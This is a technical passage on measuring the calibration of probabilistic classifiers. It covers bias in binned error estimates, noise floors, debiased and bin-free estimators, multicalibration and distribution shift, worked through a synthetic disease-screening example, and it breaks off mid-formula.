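With few bins, errors within a bin can cancel, as those of groups A and B did with equal-width bins, and this lowers the estimate. With many bins, each holds few cases, so its observed rate will differ from the prediction by chance even if the model is calibrated, and this raises the estimate. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) conclude in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* that a binned estimate can be higher or lower, on average, than the true calibration error.

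### Why wide bins hide errors

Suppose we had data on the whole population, so that chance played no part. Write g for the gap E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) at a case's predicted probability, and let 1_b be 1 if the case falls in bin b and 0 otherwise. The binned error is the sum of |E[g × 1_b]| over the bins. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so

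Σ_b |E[g × 1_b]| ≤ Σ_b E[|g| × 1_b] = E|g|.

The right-hand side is the true calibration error, because every case belongs to exactly one bin. Binning can therefore lower the population value but never raise it. The two sides are equal if g never changes sign within a bin, so a wide bin does not lower the value if the model errs in the same direction throughout it.

In the worst case, binning can hide a large calibration error. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that for any fixed set of bins and a model with continuous scores, there is a population in which the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin, the predicted probabilities are far too low for half the cases and far too high for the other half, so the errors cancel. Rossellini and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the true calibration error in general.

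Kumar and colleagues also looked for hidden errors in a real image classifier. They recalibrated it with Platt scaling and measured its calibration on 25,000 ImageNet images, using equal-mass bins and squared gaps. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, but with more bins it was at least twice as high. They conclude that earlier papers reported errors that were too low. But chance can also cause part of such a rise.

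### How small bins create errors

Suppose a bin holds m cases, each with a true probability p, and the model predicts exactly p. The observed rate then has mean p and standard deviation σ = √(p(1 − p)/m). In a large enough bin, the rate is roughly normally distributed. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is

σ × (2/√(2π)) × ∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2) dz = σ√(2/π),

because the integral equals 1. The expected chance gap is therefore about

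√(2p(1 − p)/(πm)).

If the cases in a bin have different probabilities, p(1 − p) is replaced by its average over those cases. The noise floor is the average of these chance gaps over all bins, weighted by bin size. With N cases in R equal-mass bins, each bin has m = N/R cases, so the floor is proportional to √(R/N). Using four times as many bins doubles the floor, and collecting four times as many cases halves it.

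Squared gaps behave similarly. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) considers a calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With K equal-width bins and n cases, the expected squared error is about K/(6n) if the bins are well filled. For ten bins and 1,000 cases, the square root of this expected error is 0.041.

### The noise floor in the screening example

With ten equal-mass bins of 100 patients, the formula gives a chance gap of 0.008 for each bin from group A, 0.017 for each from B, and 0.040 for the one from C. The noise floor is

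0.5 × 0.008 + 0.4 × 0.017 + 0.1 × 0.040 = 0.015.

The measured ACE is 0.022, so a perfectly calibrated model would show about two thirds of that value on average. (The normal approximation is rough for group A, where the model predicts only one event per bin, but an exact calculation gives nearly the same floor, 0.0145.)

With two bins of 500, the first contains all of group A, where the model predicts 5 events but 15 occur. The second contains groups B and C, where it predicts 75 events but only 63 occur. The differences are 10 and 12, so ACE is again 0.022, but the noise floor is only 0.007.

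The table shows other numbers of bins. The ACE values are averages over random orderings of the tied patients.

| Equal-mass bins | ACE | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.029 | 0.021 |

Two bins work well here only because the boundary happens to fall between groups A and B. With three bins, the middle bin mixes the two groups and their errors partly cancel. With twenty bins, sampling noise raises ACE well above 0.022.

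Subtracting the floor from ACE does not give the true error. If the observed rates were the true ones, the true error would be 0.022, and new samples of 1,000 patients would give an average ACE of 0.027 with ten bins. The upward bias would then be 0.005, which is smaller than the floor of 0.015. The bias is greatest for well-calibrated models, because when the true gap is large, chance is about as likely to shrink it as to widen it.

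### Finding the floor by simulation

An evaluator can find the noise floor for any version of the measure by simulating a calibrated model:

1. Keep every predicted probability as it is.
2. Draw a new outcome for each case, which is 1 with the predicted probability and 0 otherwise.
3. Compute ACE from the new outcomes, with the same bins, settings and treatment of ties.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and average the results.

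The simulated values also provide a test of whether the classifier is calibrated. The p-value is the share of draws in which ACE is at least as high as the measured value. Silva Filho and colleagues apply this test to a classifier with a class-wise ECE of 0.1787. About 1.6% of 1,000 draws gave a higher value, so they reject the hypothesis that the classifier is calibrated.

In the screening example, about 6% of draws would reach the measured ACE of 0.022 with ten bins, but only 0.4% would with two, so the evidence against the model looks much stronger with two bins even though ACE is the same. The p-value also depends on how the test counts ties. Silva Filho and colleagues count only draws above the measured value, which lowers the ten-bin p-value from about 6% to about 4%, below the usual cut-off of 5%.

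A variant called consistency resampling also redraws the predictions, with replacement, before drawing outcomes, to account for random variation in which cases the sample contains. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues recommend it in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019), and *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) notes that it works with any estimator of calibration error. But *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) cites a 2019 finding that the method's p-values were too low, so it rejected calibrated models too often.

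The noise floor also complicates comparisons between models, because it depends on their scores. Suppose half of all cases have the outcome. A perfect model that predicts each case with certainty has a noise floor of 0. A model that always predicts 0.5 is also calibrated, but its floor is 0.040 with 1,000 cases and ten bins. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore object to ranking models by their raw estimates. The test may reject calibration only for the model with the lower estimate. It helps to report each model's floor next to its ACE.

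A low p-value is evidence that the model is miscalibrated, but not that the error is large, because with enough patients even a trivial error will be statistically significant.

### What a bootstrap interval can and cannot show

Evaluators usually express uncertainty about an estimate with a bootstrap interval. They draw 1,000 patients from the sample with replacement, keeping each patient's prediction and outcome together, and recompute ACE. After many repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recomputed values form a 95% interval. With ten bins, the interval for the screening example runs from roughly 0.016 to 0.037.

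The measured value of 0.022 is in the lower part of this interval because resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data. The problem is worst when the true value is near zero. For a calibrated model with the same scores, ACE averages 0.015, but its bootstrap values average about √2 times that, or 0.021. Nearly all of them are above zero, so the interval excludes the true value of 0. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of miscalibration, and the simulation above is the right way to test for it.

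Lane notes that consistency resampling can work with smaller datasets than the ordinary bootstrap, but it needs a known or estimated relation between predictions and true frequencies. The ordinary bootstrap is most useful when the error is far above the noise floor.

### Correcting the bias

For squared gaps, a simple correction removes most of the bias. The expected squared gap in a bin is the squared true gap plus the variance of the observed rate, so we can estimate that variance and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues took this debiased estimator from the meteorological literature:

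1. Square the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate ȳ_b in each bin.
2. Subtract ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1), where n_b is the number of cases in the bin.
3. Multiply each result by the bin's share of the cases and add them up.
4. Take the square root, or report 0 if the sum is negative.

Here is the calculation for the screening example with one bin per group.

| Group | Squared gap | Correction | Share of patients |
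|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00040 | 0.00006 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.00090 | 0.00005 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.00250 | 0.1 |

The result is 0.016, compared with 0.024 without the correction. Most of the reduction comes from group C. Its observed rate equals the prediction, but the estimator still subtracts the typical sampling error for 100 such patients. The correction is right on average, but it can be too large or too small in any one sample.

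Kumar and colleagues show that the number of cases needed for a reliable estimate grows with the number of bins, but only with its square root if the estimate is corrected for bias. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the debiased estimates were much closer to the reference value than the uncorrected ones, especially with small samples or many bins.

ACE uses absolute gaps, which cannot be corrected exactly for sampling noise. *V-ECE* proves this with a model that always predicts 0.5. If the true rate is θ, the calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. The average value of any estimator based on n outcomes is a polynomial in θ, so it cannot equal |θ − 0.5| for every θ, because |θ − 0.5| has a sharp corner at 0.5 and polynomials are smooth.

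### Letting the data choose the number of bins

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, propose a method that chooses the number of bins automatically, the monotone sweep:

1. Sort the cases by score and divide them into two equal-mass bins.
2. Check that the observed rate does not fall from one bin to the next.
3. If it does not fall, repeat the check with one more bin.
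4. Stop when the rate falls somewhere, and compute the calibration error with the previous number of bins.

The method assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, so any fall in the observed rates must be due to chance. Roelofs and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for models trained by maximum likelihood. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), for example, uses the method for all its measurements of language models.

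Groups A and B violate this assumption if their observed rates are the true ones. With two bins, the observed rates are 0.03 and 0.126, so the sweep continues. With three, they are about 0.03, 0.025 and 0.18, so it stops and uses two bins. The result, 0.022, is close to the right answer only because a bin boundary separates A from B. If A had 400 patients and B had 500, with the same rates, the sweep would still choose two bins, but the first would mix the groups. With absolute gaps, the measured error would then be 0.017 instead of 0.023.

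### How the estimators compare

Measuring an estimator's bias requires knowing the true error, so Roelofs and colleagues used simulated data for which they could calculate it. They started with the predictions of ten image classifiers covering four network designs and three datasets. For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its top-class scores and another to the relation between score and accuracy. They then generated 1,000 artificial datasets from the two curves and compared the average estimate with the true error. All the estimates used squared gaps, and those that needed a fixed number of bins used 15.

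Equal-mass bins consistently had less bias than equal-width bins. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where the scores were less concentrated near 1.

With equal-mass bins, the sweep's average bias was about 31% smaller than the debiased estimator's, but the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models. Both did better than the standard ECE, which can be hard to interpret in small samples. With 200 cases, a measured ECE of 12% could mean a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed.

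The choice of estimator also affected which recalibration method looked best. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether each estimator would identify the best method among histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. The sweep identified the best method for seven classifiers, and the standard binned error did so for only three, about as many as random guessing would.

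These results probably favour the sweep, because every fitted accuracy curve rises with the score, as the method assumes. The "right" recalibration method was also determined from fitted curves, not from a known truth. Equal-mass bins also reduced the bias of the other binned estimators, so the evidence for them does not depend on the sweep.

In *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021) are less positive about equal-mass bins. They tested estimators on samples of 30 to 500 cases, using 540 combinations of artificial data and trained models. For the top-class error, equal-mass bins did poorly unless cases near a boundary could count partly towards two bins. They suspect that letting the boundaries depend on the data makes the estimates more variable. Roelofs and colleagues looked at average bias, whereas Posocco and Bonnefoy judged estimators by their 95th-percentile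 error, which penalises variability. They advise against measuring calibration on the smallest samples, where every estimator had large errors.

### What theory says about the number of bins

Futami and Fujisawa derive limits on both sources of error. For B equal-width bins and n cases, the expected distance between the binned estimate and the true calibration error is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2/n).

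The first term bounds the error that binning hides, and the second bounds the error that sampling noise adds. L is the maximum rate at which the true frequency can change with the score. The sum is smallest when B is proportional to the cube root of n. The total error then shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases. The rates are the same for equal-mass bins, although the formula is longer.

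The cube-root rule gives a way to scale the number of bins but not a starting number. With L = 1 and 1,000 cases, the formula gives its smallest error bound at about 23 bins, but that bound is 0.27, which is far too loose to be useful. The theory also assumes continuous scores and a true frequency that changes smoothly with them, but the screening model has only three distinct scores.

A common alternative is to set the number of bins to the square root of the number of cases, which gives 32 bins for 1,000 cases. Posocco and Bonnefoy found that this rule adds bins slightly too quickly as the sample grows, which fits the theory.

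Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives an exact formula for a different problem, testing forecasts of continuous outcomes such as tomorrow's temperature. Each forecast is a whole probability distribution, and the test uses the predicted probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The maximum number of bins is

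n²ε⁴ / (8z²), rounded down,

where ε is the smallest error the test must detect and z is the normal quantile at 1 − R/2. R is the acceptable sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities. With 5,000 cases, an error of 0.127 and R = 0.1, the formula gives 303 bins.

The formula does not apply to the class probabilities that ACE measures. In the screening example, with 1,000 patients and an error of 0.022, it would allow no bins, yet the two-bin test gave strong evidence of miscalibration. It is still best to use the finest bins that leave the test enough power.

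### V-ECE

A newer estimator avoids bins. *V-ECE* rests on the observation that if we knew whether the model was too high or too low at each score, we could estimate the calibration error without knowing by how much. It works as follows:

1. Divide the cases into five parts.
2. Fit a recalibration method on four parts and apply it to the fifth.
3. For each case in the fifth part, take y − p if the recalibrated probability is above the original prediction p, and p − y if it is below. If they are equal, take 0.
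4. Repeat until each part has been held out once, average over all cases, and report 0 if the average is negative.

The average of these values is the size of the true gap when the direction is right, and the negative of that size when it is wrong. Because the directions come from other cases, chance cannot systematically inflate the estimate. Its expected value is never above the true calibration error before negative results are set to 0.

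Isotonic regression would work well in the screening example. Its merged probability for groups A and B, about 0.026, is above A's prediction and below B's, so it moves both predictions in the right direction. Group A contributes 15 − 5 = 10 events, B contributes 20 − 8 = 12, and C contributes none. The estimate is therefore 0.022 if all five fits agree on the directions. Temperature scaling would fail because it moves the predictions for A and B in the same direction. The contributions of 10 and 12 would then have opposite signs, and the estimate would be at most 0.002. By default, *V-ECE* starts with temperature scaling and improves it with decision trees.

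V-ECE's developers tested it on 176 binary classifiers, using artificial outcomes so that they knew the true errors. For absolute gaps, default V-ECE was about as accurate as ACE, the ordinary binned estimate with 15 equal-mass bins. A version with a simpler recalibration method was slightly more accurate than both. Most estimators that use the same cases for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. But V-ECE tends to underestimate the error, typically giving 84% of the true value. The older kind of estimator was also better at ranking the models on each dataset by absolute error.

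V-ECE is therefore a useful check on ACE. If ACE is high and V-ECE is close to zero, the apparent miscalibration may be due to chance, or it may be real but the recalibration method failed to find its direction.

### Choosing bins and sample size in practice

If a model gives only a few distinct scores, the simplest choice is one bin per score, because these are the largest bins that don't mix scores. With these bins, ACE in the screening example is still 0.022 and the noise floor is 0.009. Using one bin per score also suits the round confidence values that language models give. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on one set of questions differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins.

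For continuous scores, the cube root of the number of cases is a reasonable number of bins to start with, giving 10 bins for 1,000 cases and about 22 for 10,000. The evaluator can then double the number of bins and check whether ACE rises by much more than the noise floor does. In the screening example, going from one bin to two raises ACE by 0.020 and the floor by only 0.001, which shows that using a single bin missed errors. Going from ten to twenty raises ACE by 0.007 and the floor by 0.006, so the extra bins add mostly noise.

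The required sample size depends on the smallest error that matters. Roelofs and colleagues found that reliably detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and that with fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. They assumed scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Predictions for rare outcomes are less noisy in absolute terms, because p(1 − p) is small when p is close to 0. Its average is 0.049 in the screening example, compared with 0.167 for evenly spread scores. Even so, the clinic would need about 9,000 patients if it wanted ten bins and a noise floor of 0.005 instead of 0.015.

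## What a low calibration error can hide

More data lowers the noise floor, but even if a model's true calibration error is known to be zero, its predictions can still be uninformative, or wrong for whole groups of patients. To rule out chance effects, we again treat the observed rates in the screening example as the true rates.

### Uninformative predictions

A model that always predicts the average outcome is perfectly calibrated. In the screening example, it would give every patient a predicted risk of 0.078. All the scores would be tied, so the AUC would be 0.5, and a clinic with a threshold of 0.025 would treat everyone. Judged by calibration error alone, it would still look better than the original model, which has an error of 0.022.

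The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, ranks the two the other way round. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

BS = (1/N) × Σ_i (p_i − y_i)².

A lower Brier score is better. In group A, each sick patient adds 0.99² to the sum of squared errors and each healthy patient adds 0.01². The sum over all 1,000 patients is 47.7, so the Brier score is 0.0477. The constant prediction scores 0.0719.

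A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 shows where the difference comes from. Among cases with the same prediction p and an event rate of o, the average squared difference is (p − o)² + o(1 − o). Write ō for the overall event rate. Averaged over all cases, o(1 − o) equals ō(1 − ō) minus the average of (o − ō)². Therefore

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where reliability is the average of (p − o)², resolution is the average of (o − ō)², and uncertainty is ō(1 − ō).

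| Group | Share of patients | (p − o)² | (o − ō)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.00040 | 0.00230 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.00090 | 0.00336 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.22278 |
| Weighted average | | 0.00056 | 0.02478 |

Uncertainty is 0.078 × 0.922 = 0.07192, and 0.00056 − 0.02478 + 0.07192 gives 0.0477 again.

Despite its name, reliability is an error, so lower is better. Its square root is the calibration error of 0.024 we found earlier with squared gaps. Resolution is higher when event rates differ more between scores. The constant prediction has a resolution of zero, which is why it does so badly. An evaluator can detect an uninformative model by checking the AUC or comparing the Brier score with that of the constant prediction. The screening model's Brier score is 34% lower than the constant prediction's.

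The Brier score and log-loss are both proper scoring rules. If the true probability is q, a prediction of p has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that proper scores reward calibration and sharpness together. Forecasts are sharp when they are concentrated, which for a binary outcome means close to 0 or 1.

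For the same reason, a proper score can't replace a calibration measure. Reliability makes up only about 1% of the screening model's Brier score. Giving each group its observed rate would lower the score only from 0.0477 to 0.0471, but it would change the decision for all 900 patients in groups A and B. Nixon and colleagues also point out that models trained to minimise a proper score are often miscalibrated.

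A high Brier score is also hard to interpret. Gopalan and Hu note that the outcome may be largely random or may follow a pattern too complex for the model to learn. Prati and Johari (2026) stress in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that the score also depends on how common the outcome is. For a disease that affects 1% of people, a constant prediction of 0.01 scores 0.0099, lower than the screening model's 0.0477. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same cases.

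### Subgroups with opposite errors

An informative model with no calibration error can still be wrong for large groups of people. For example, if each screening group's score is its observed rate, the scores can still be too low for the smokers in a group and too high for the non-smokers.

| Score | Smokers | Events among smokers | Non-smokers | Events among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (A) | 250 | 13 (rate 0.052) | 250 | 2 (rate 0.008) |
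| 0.02 (B) | 200 | 7 (rate 0.035) | 200 | 1 (rate 0.005) |
| 0.55 (C) | 50 | 35 (rate 0.70) | 50 | 20 (rate 0.40) |

Over all patients, the calibration error is still 0. It is 0.032 among smokers, because the model underestimates their risk at every score, and 0.032 among non-smokers, because the model overestimates theirs. At a threshold of 0.025, the clinic treats 250 non-smokers whose risk is 0.008 and does not treat 200 smokers whose risk is 0.035. Narrower bins can reveal errors that cancel inside a wide bin, but they can't reveal these errors, because smokers and non-smokers have the same scores.

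In *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, Hoessly (2026) constructs a similar case with a threshold of 0.5. Half of the 100 patients have a score of 0.8 and half have 0.2, and both scores are right on average. But only 40% of the men with a score of 0.8 have the event, so treating none of the men would be better than following the model. Of the women with a score of 0.2, 60% have the event, so treating all of the women would be better than following the model.

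Computing the calibration error separately for each subgroup is the obvious check, but someone has to decide which subgroups to check. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter standard, called multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. It applies to a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap and can include every group that a simple rule can pick out, such as smokers over 60 with diabetes. A model is α-multicalibrated if, in every group and at every score v, the event rate among members with that score is within α of v. The formal definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group, since some scores are too rare to check.

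The motivating example for multicalibration is a lender that gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average repayment rate as their score. These scores are calibrated within the community, so checking the community as a whole finds nothing wrong, but the lender turns down members who would have repaid. Multicalibration requires correct scores for those members too, if one of the rules it uses to define groups can identify them.

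The algorithm looks for a group and a score at which the average prediction is too far from the event rate, corrects those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more violations. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, and that the algorithm can start from any model without making its squared error much worse.

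*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, gives three reasons why industry has made little use of multicalibration. Many methods require users to specify the groups by hand, some don't scale, and some worsen other measures such as log-loss. The theorem doesn't rule out this last problem, because it covers only squared error. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary recalibration, such as isotonic regression, sometimes gave better multicalibration than reserving part of the data for a special correction.

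Checking subgroups finds errors that a check of the whole population misses. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) tested several models on US census data and a 1998 data-mining benchmark, and in most cases the subgroup measure of calibration error was significantly higher than the overall one. But the measures were mostly noise unless they accounted for the noise in each subgroup's estimate. The worst of many small subgroups will look bad by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated, so each subgroup's error needs to be compared with the error expected there from chance alone.

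A small subgroup can have a large calibration error without raising the overall error much. For example, a group that makes up 1% of patients and has a calibration error of 0.2 can add at most 0.002 to the overall error. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore divides each subgroup's error by the subgroup's share of the data and reports the largest result.

An evaluator can also use the data to find the groups. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict the outcome, then group cases that the trees treat alike into "pockets". They form the pockets on one sample and test the errors of the model being evaluated on another. Two recalibrated classifiers for detecting fluid around the lung on chest X-rays had no detectable error on average.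 But they underestimated the probability by 23 to 28 percentage points in a pocket with 3% of the images, and overestimated it by 5 to 8 points in another pocket. The overall check compared only the average prediction with the overall rate, so ACE might have detected some of these errors.

### Grouping cases by their outcome

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. MedFuse, which combines health records with chest X-rays, had an average ECE of 2.1%, but its average error was 49.2% among patients who had the condition being predicted and 8.9% among those who didn't. They call this severe class-dependent miscalibration, and report that their main findings also held with other numbers of bins and with adaptive bins.

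This difference isn't evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated model would show it too. A prediction of p is off by 1 − p for a patient who has the condition and by p for one who doesn't. In a calibrated model, a share p of the patients with score p have the condition. If π is the overall share with the condition, the average errors are

E[p(1 − p)]/π for patients with the condition, and

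E[p(1 − p)]/(1 − π) for patients without it.

If a model is perfectly calibrated and a proportion π of people are sick, its average error among the sick is (1 − π)/π times its average error among the healthy, however good the model is. When we use each screening group's observed rate of disease as its predicted probability, the calibration error is 0, but the average error is 0.604 among the sick and 0.051 among the healthy. The ratio is 922/78, or about 12.

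The study's own figures fit this explanation. About 8.6% of the training patients had an acute heart attack, so a calibrated model would have a ratio of about 10.7. MedFuse's errors for this condition were 86.9% and 8.1%, a ratio of 10.8, and its ordinary ECE was 0.8%. (The study compares accuracy with the model's confidence in its predicted class, but this gives the same result when nearly all the probabilities are below 0.5.)

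Lerch and colleagues call the underlying problem the forecaster's dilemma. Forecasters who are judged only on disasters do well to predict disaster every time. In a simulation, they compared the best possible forecast of a number with an "extremist" forecast that was always 2.5 too high. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the extremist forecast. Among the cases with the highest outcomes, about 5% of the total, the extremist forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

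Lechuga López and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained MedFuse with more weight on patients who had rare conditions. The extra weight reduced the error among patients with the condition but raised the average ECE from 2.1% to 4.9%.

A fair calibration test uses groups that someone could have identified before the outcome was known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities. One gets forecasts of 80% and has rain on eight days out of ten, and the other gets forecasts of 20% and has rain on two. The mayor of the wetter city may complain that the forecasts were too high for its two sunny days, but nobody could have identified those days in advance. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise advises evaluators to group forecasts by their predicted value. Grouping by the predicted class is also fair, since it too is known before the outcome.

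The error among sick patients is still useful, but as a reflection of how well the model separates them from healthy ones. Prati and Johari treat a squared version of it as the counterpart of the true-positive rate. This error matters if a hospital uses selective prediction, in which the model refers only uncertain cases to a doctor. A heart-attack patient with a score of 0.03 looks like a confident negative and won't be referred, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. The study's warning about this safeguard is therefore valid, but the hospital needs a more informative model or a different referral rule, since recalibration won't help.

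### Small probabilities and rare high-risk cases

ACE averages absolute gaps, so a gap of 0.009 counts the same anywhere on the probability scale. If a model predicts 0.001 and the true rate is 0.01, ten times as many events happen as predicted. If it predicts 0.300 and the true rate is 0.309, only 3% more happen than predicted. The Brier score also treats these errors equally, but log-loss penalises the first about 70 times as heavily as the second.

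Which error matters more depends on the decision threshold. If a missed event is 199 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.005, and only the error near zero leads to the wrong choice. At a threshold of 0.305, only the other error leads to the wrong choice.

A low average can also hide large errors that affect few people. Suppose a model screens 10,000 people and gives ten of them a probability of 0.9, although their true risk is 0.4. These ten add only 0.0005 to the true calibration error. With ten bins and scores otherwise like those in the screening example, the noise floor would be about 0.005, ten times as high.

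Equal-mass bins make such cases even harder to find because they become very wide where predictions are sparse. Here the ten people share a bin with 990 others.

Maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, doesn't shrink when few people are affected. It suits applications where a large error anywhere on the scale would be unacceptable, or where users have many different thresholds. But the evaluator must give the sparse region its own bin and collect enough cases to fill it. In the screening example, the largest true gap is 0.03, in group B. Group C has only 100 patients, and chance alone gives it an average measured gap of 0.040, so the largest measured gap will often be in group C, the only group whose predictions are right.

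If the threshold is known, a local check is better. Hoessly recommends comparing the threshold with two event rates:

- Among cases at or above the threshold, the event rate should be higher than the threshold. Otherwise treating no one would be at least as good as using the model.
- Among cases below the threshold, the event rate should be lower than the threshold. Otherwise treating everyone would be at least as good.

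At a threshold of 0.025, the screening model passes the first check, because 63 of the 500 patients in groups B and C have the disease, a rate of 0.126. It fails the second check, because the rate in group A is 0.03.

The first check misses the problem in group B because group C raises the average. Group B's rate of 0.02 is too low to justify treatment. The evaluator should therefore also look at a narrow band on each side of the threshold. A band from 0.025 to 0.1 contains only group B, so it reveals the error. But narrow bands need plenty of data. If we no longer assume that the observed rates are the true ones, 15 events among 500 patients are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.018 to 0.049, a range that includes the threshold.

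### Changed conditions

A calibration error describes the population that supplied the test data. Suppose the clinic's calibrated scores have an error of 0 in its current region, and it starts screening in a region where the disease is about half as common. Sick and healthy people each have the same mix of scores as before, but there are twice as many healthy people for each sick person.

| Score | Sick | Healthy | New event rate |
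|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (A) | 15 | 970 | 0.015 |
| 0.02 (B) | 8 | 784 | 0.010 |
| 0.55 (C) | 55 | 90 | 0.379 |

The AUC is still 0.842, since prevalence doesn't affect it. The calibration error rises from 0 to 0.025, which is higher than the original miscalibrated model's error. The clinic would treat all 985 people in group A, although their risk is now below the threshold.

In this case, Elkan's formula for a change in prevalence corrects the predictions by halving their odds, which gives exactly the new event rates. But real hospitals usually differ in more than prevalence.

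In a recent example, Modenesi and colleagues tested APACHE IVa, an established score for predicting deaths among intensive-care patients, on 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals. It predicted a mortality of 11.0%, but only 8.1% of patients died. The error also varied between groups of similar patients.

| Patients | Predicted mortality | Observed mortality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Low-risk pocket (half of the stays) | 5.4% | 2.4% |
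| Moderate-risk pocket | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Mostly ventilated patients | 21.2% | 16.9% |

The pocket results are exploratory, and the evidence for an error among the ventilated patients is weak. Even so, the results show why applying the same correction to every patient may not be enough. Adjusting the odds to match the overall death rate would lower the average prediction in the low-risk pocket to roughly 3.9%, still well above the observed rate. In the moderate-risk pocket, it would lower the average to about 4.1%, turning a nearly correct prediction into an underestimate. A second model, which Modenesi and colleagues trained and recalibrated on other hospitals in the same dataset, had no detectable error overall or in any of these pockets.

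Using a model can change the outcomes it predicts. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) points out that if high scores trigger an effective treatment, the model will seem to overestimate risk, even if its predictions are right for untreated patients. Suppose treatment prevents 30 of the 55 events in group C. The observed rate falls to 0.25, and a routine recalibration would lower the score to match. If the hospital reserved the treatment for patients with scores above 0.3, it would then stop treating the patients it had been helping.

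Before correcting an apparent overestimate, an evaluator should find out who received treatment because of the score. To detect other changes, the evaluator can compare predicted and observed events for each hospital and period, and repeat the full calibration check when the two start to diverge.

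## Measures that do not depend on bins

Whatever bins are used, a tiny change to the predictions can cause a large change in ACE, and for many models no amount of data is enough to estimate the true calibration error reliably.

### Small changes and large jumps

Suppose half of all cases are certain to have the outcome and the other half are certain not to. A model that predicts 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated. If the predictions change slightly, to 0.5 − ε for the cases without the outcome and 0.5 + ε for the cases with it, the outcome rate is 0 at the lower score and 1 at the higher score. The true calibration error therefore jumps from 0 to 0.5 − ε, however small ε is.

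Gopalan and Hu use this example, with one case of each kind, to show that ECE with equal-width bins is arbitrary. If the number of bins is even, a bin edge at 0.5 separates the two scores, and ECE is 0.5 − ε. If the number is odd, both scores fall in the bin centered on 0.5, their errors cancel, and ECE is 0.

Equal-mass bins don't help, because they depend only on the order of the scores. With many cases and ten bins, the first five bins hold only cases without the outcome and the last five hold only cases with it, so ACE is 0.5 − ε. With eleven bins, the middle bin holds both kinds of case, and ACE is ten elevenths of that value. Rounding the scores to two decimals would bring ACE back to roughly zero.

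The jump in ACE is computed correctly, because the altered scores separate the two kinds of cases and the frequency at each score is far from 0.5. But a developer who sees an ACE of nearly 0.5 can't tell from it whether the model is badly wrong or could be fixed by changing its scores in the ninth decimal place.

### Why the true calibration error cannot be estimated in general

Suppose a calibrated model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that no two people share a score. If we draw 100 million people and treat them as a population of their own, each score belongs to one person, who either has the outcome or doesn't. The frequency of the outcome at every score is therefore 0 or 1, and the true calibration error in this new population is the average distance between score and outcome, about 1/3.

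But a random sample of 1,000 people from the list looks like a random sample from the original population unless it includes the same person twice, which happens in about one sample in 200. An estimator that correctly gives about 0 for the original population will therefore also give about 0 for the list, where the right answer is 1/3.

Rossellini and colleagues build their 2025 theorem on this idea, using a list of n² people. The theorem covers any procedure that produces a model from n cases, whether by training, recalibration or both. Suppose the procedure guarantees, for every possible population, that the model's true calibration error is at most c with probability at least 1 − δ. Let S be the smallest number of distinct values that covers all but a share γ of the model's predictions. Then

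P(S ≤ n²) ≥ 1 − 2e(c + δ + 1/n)/σ²,

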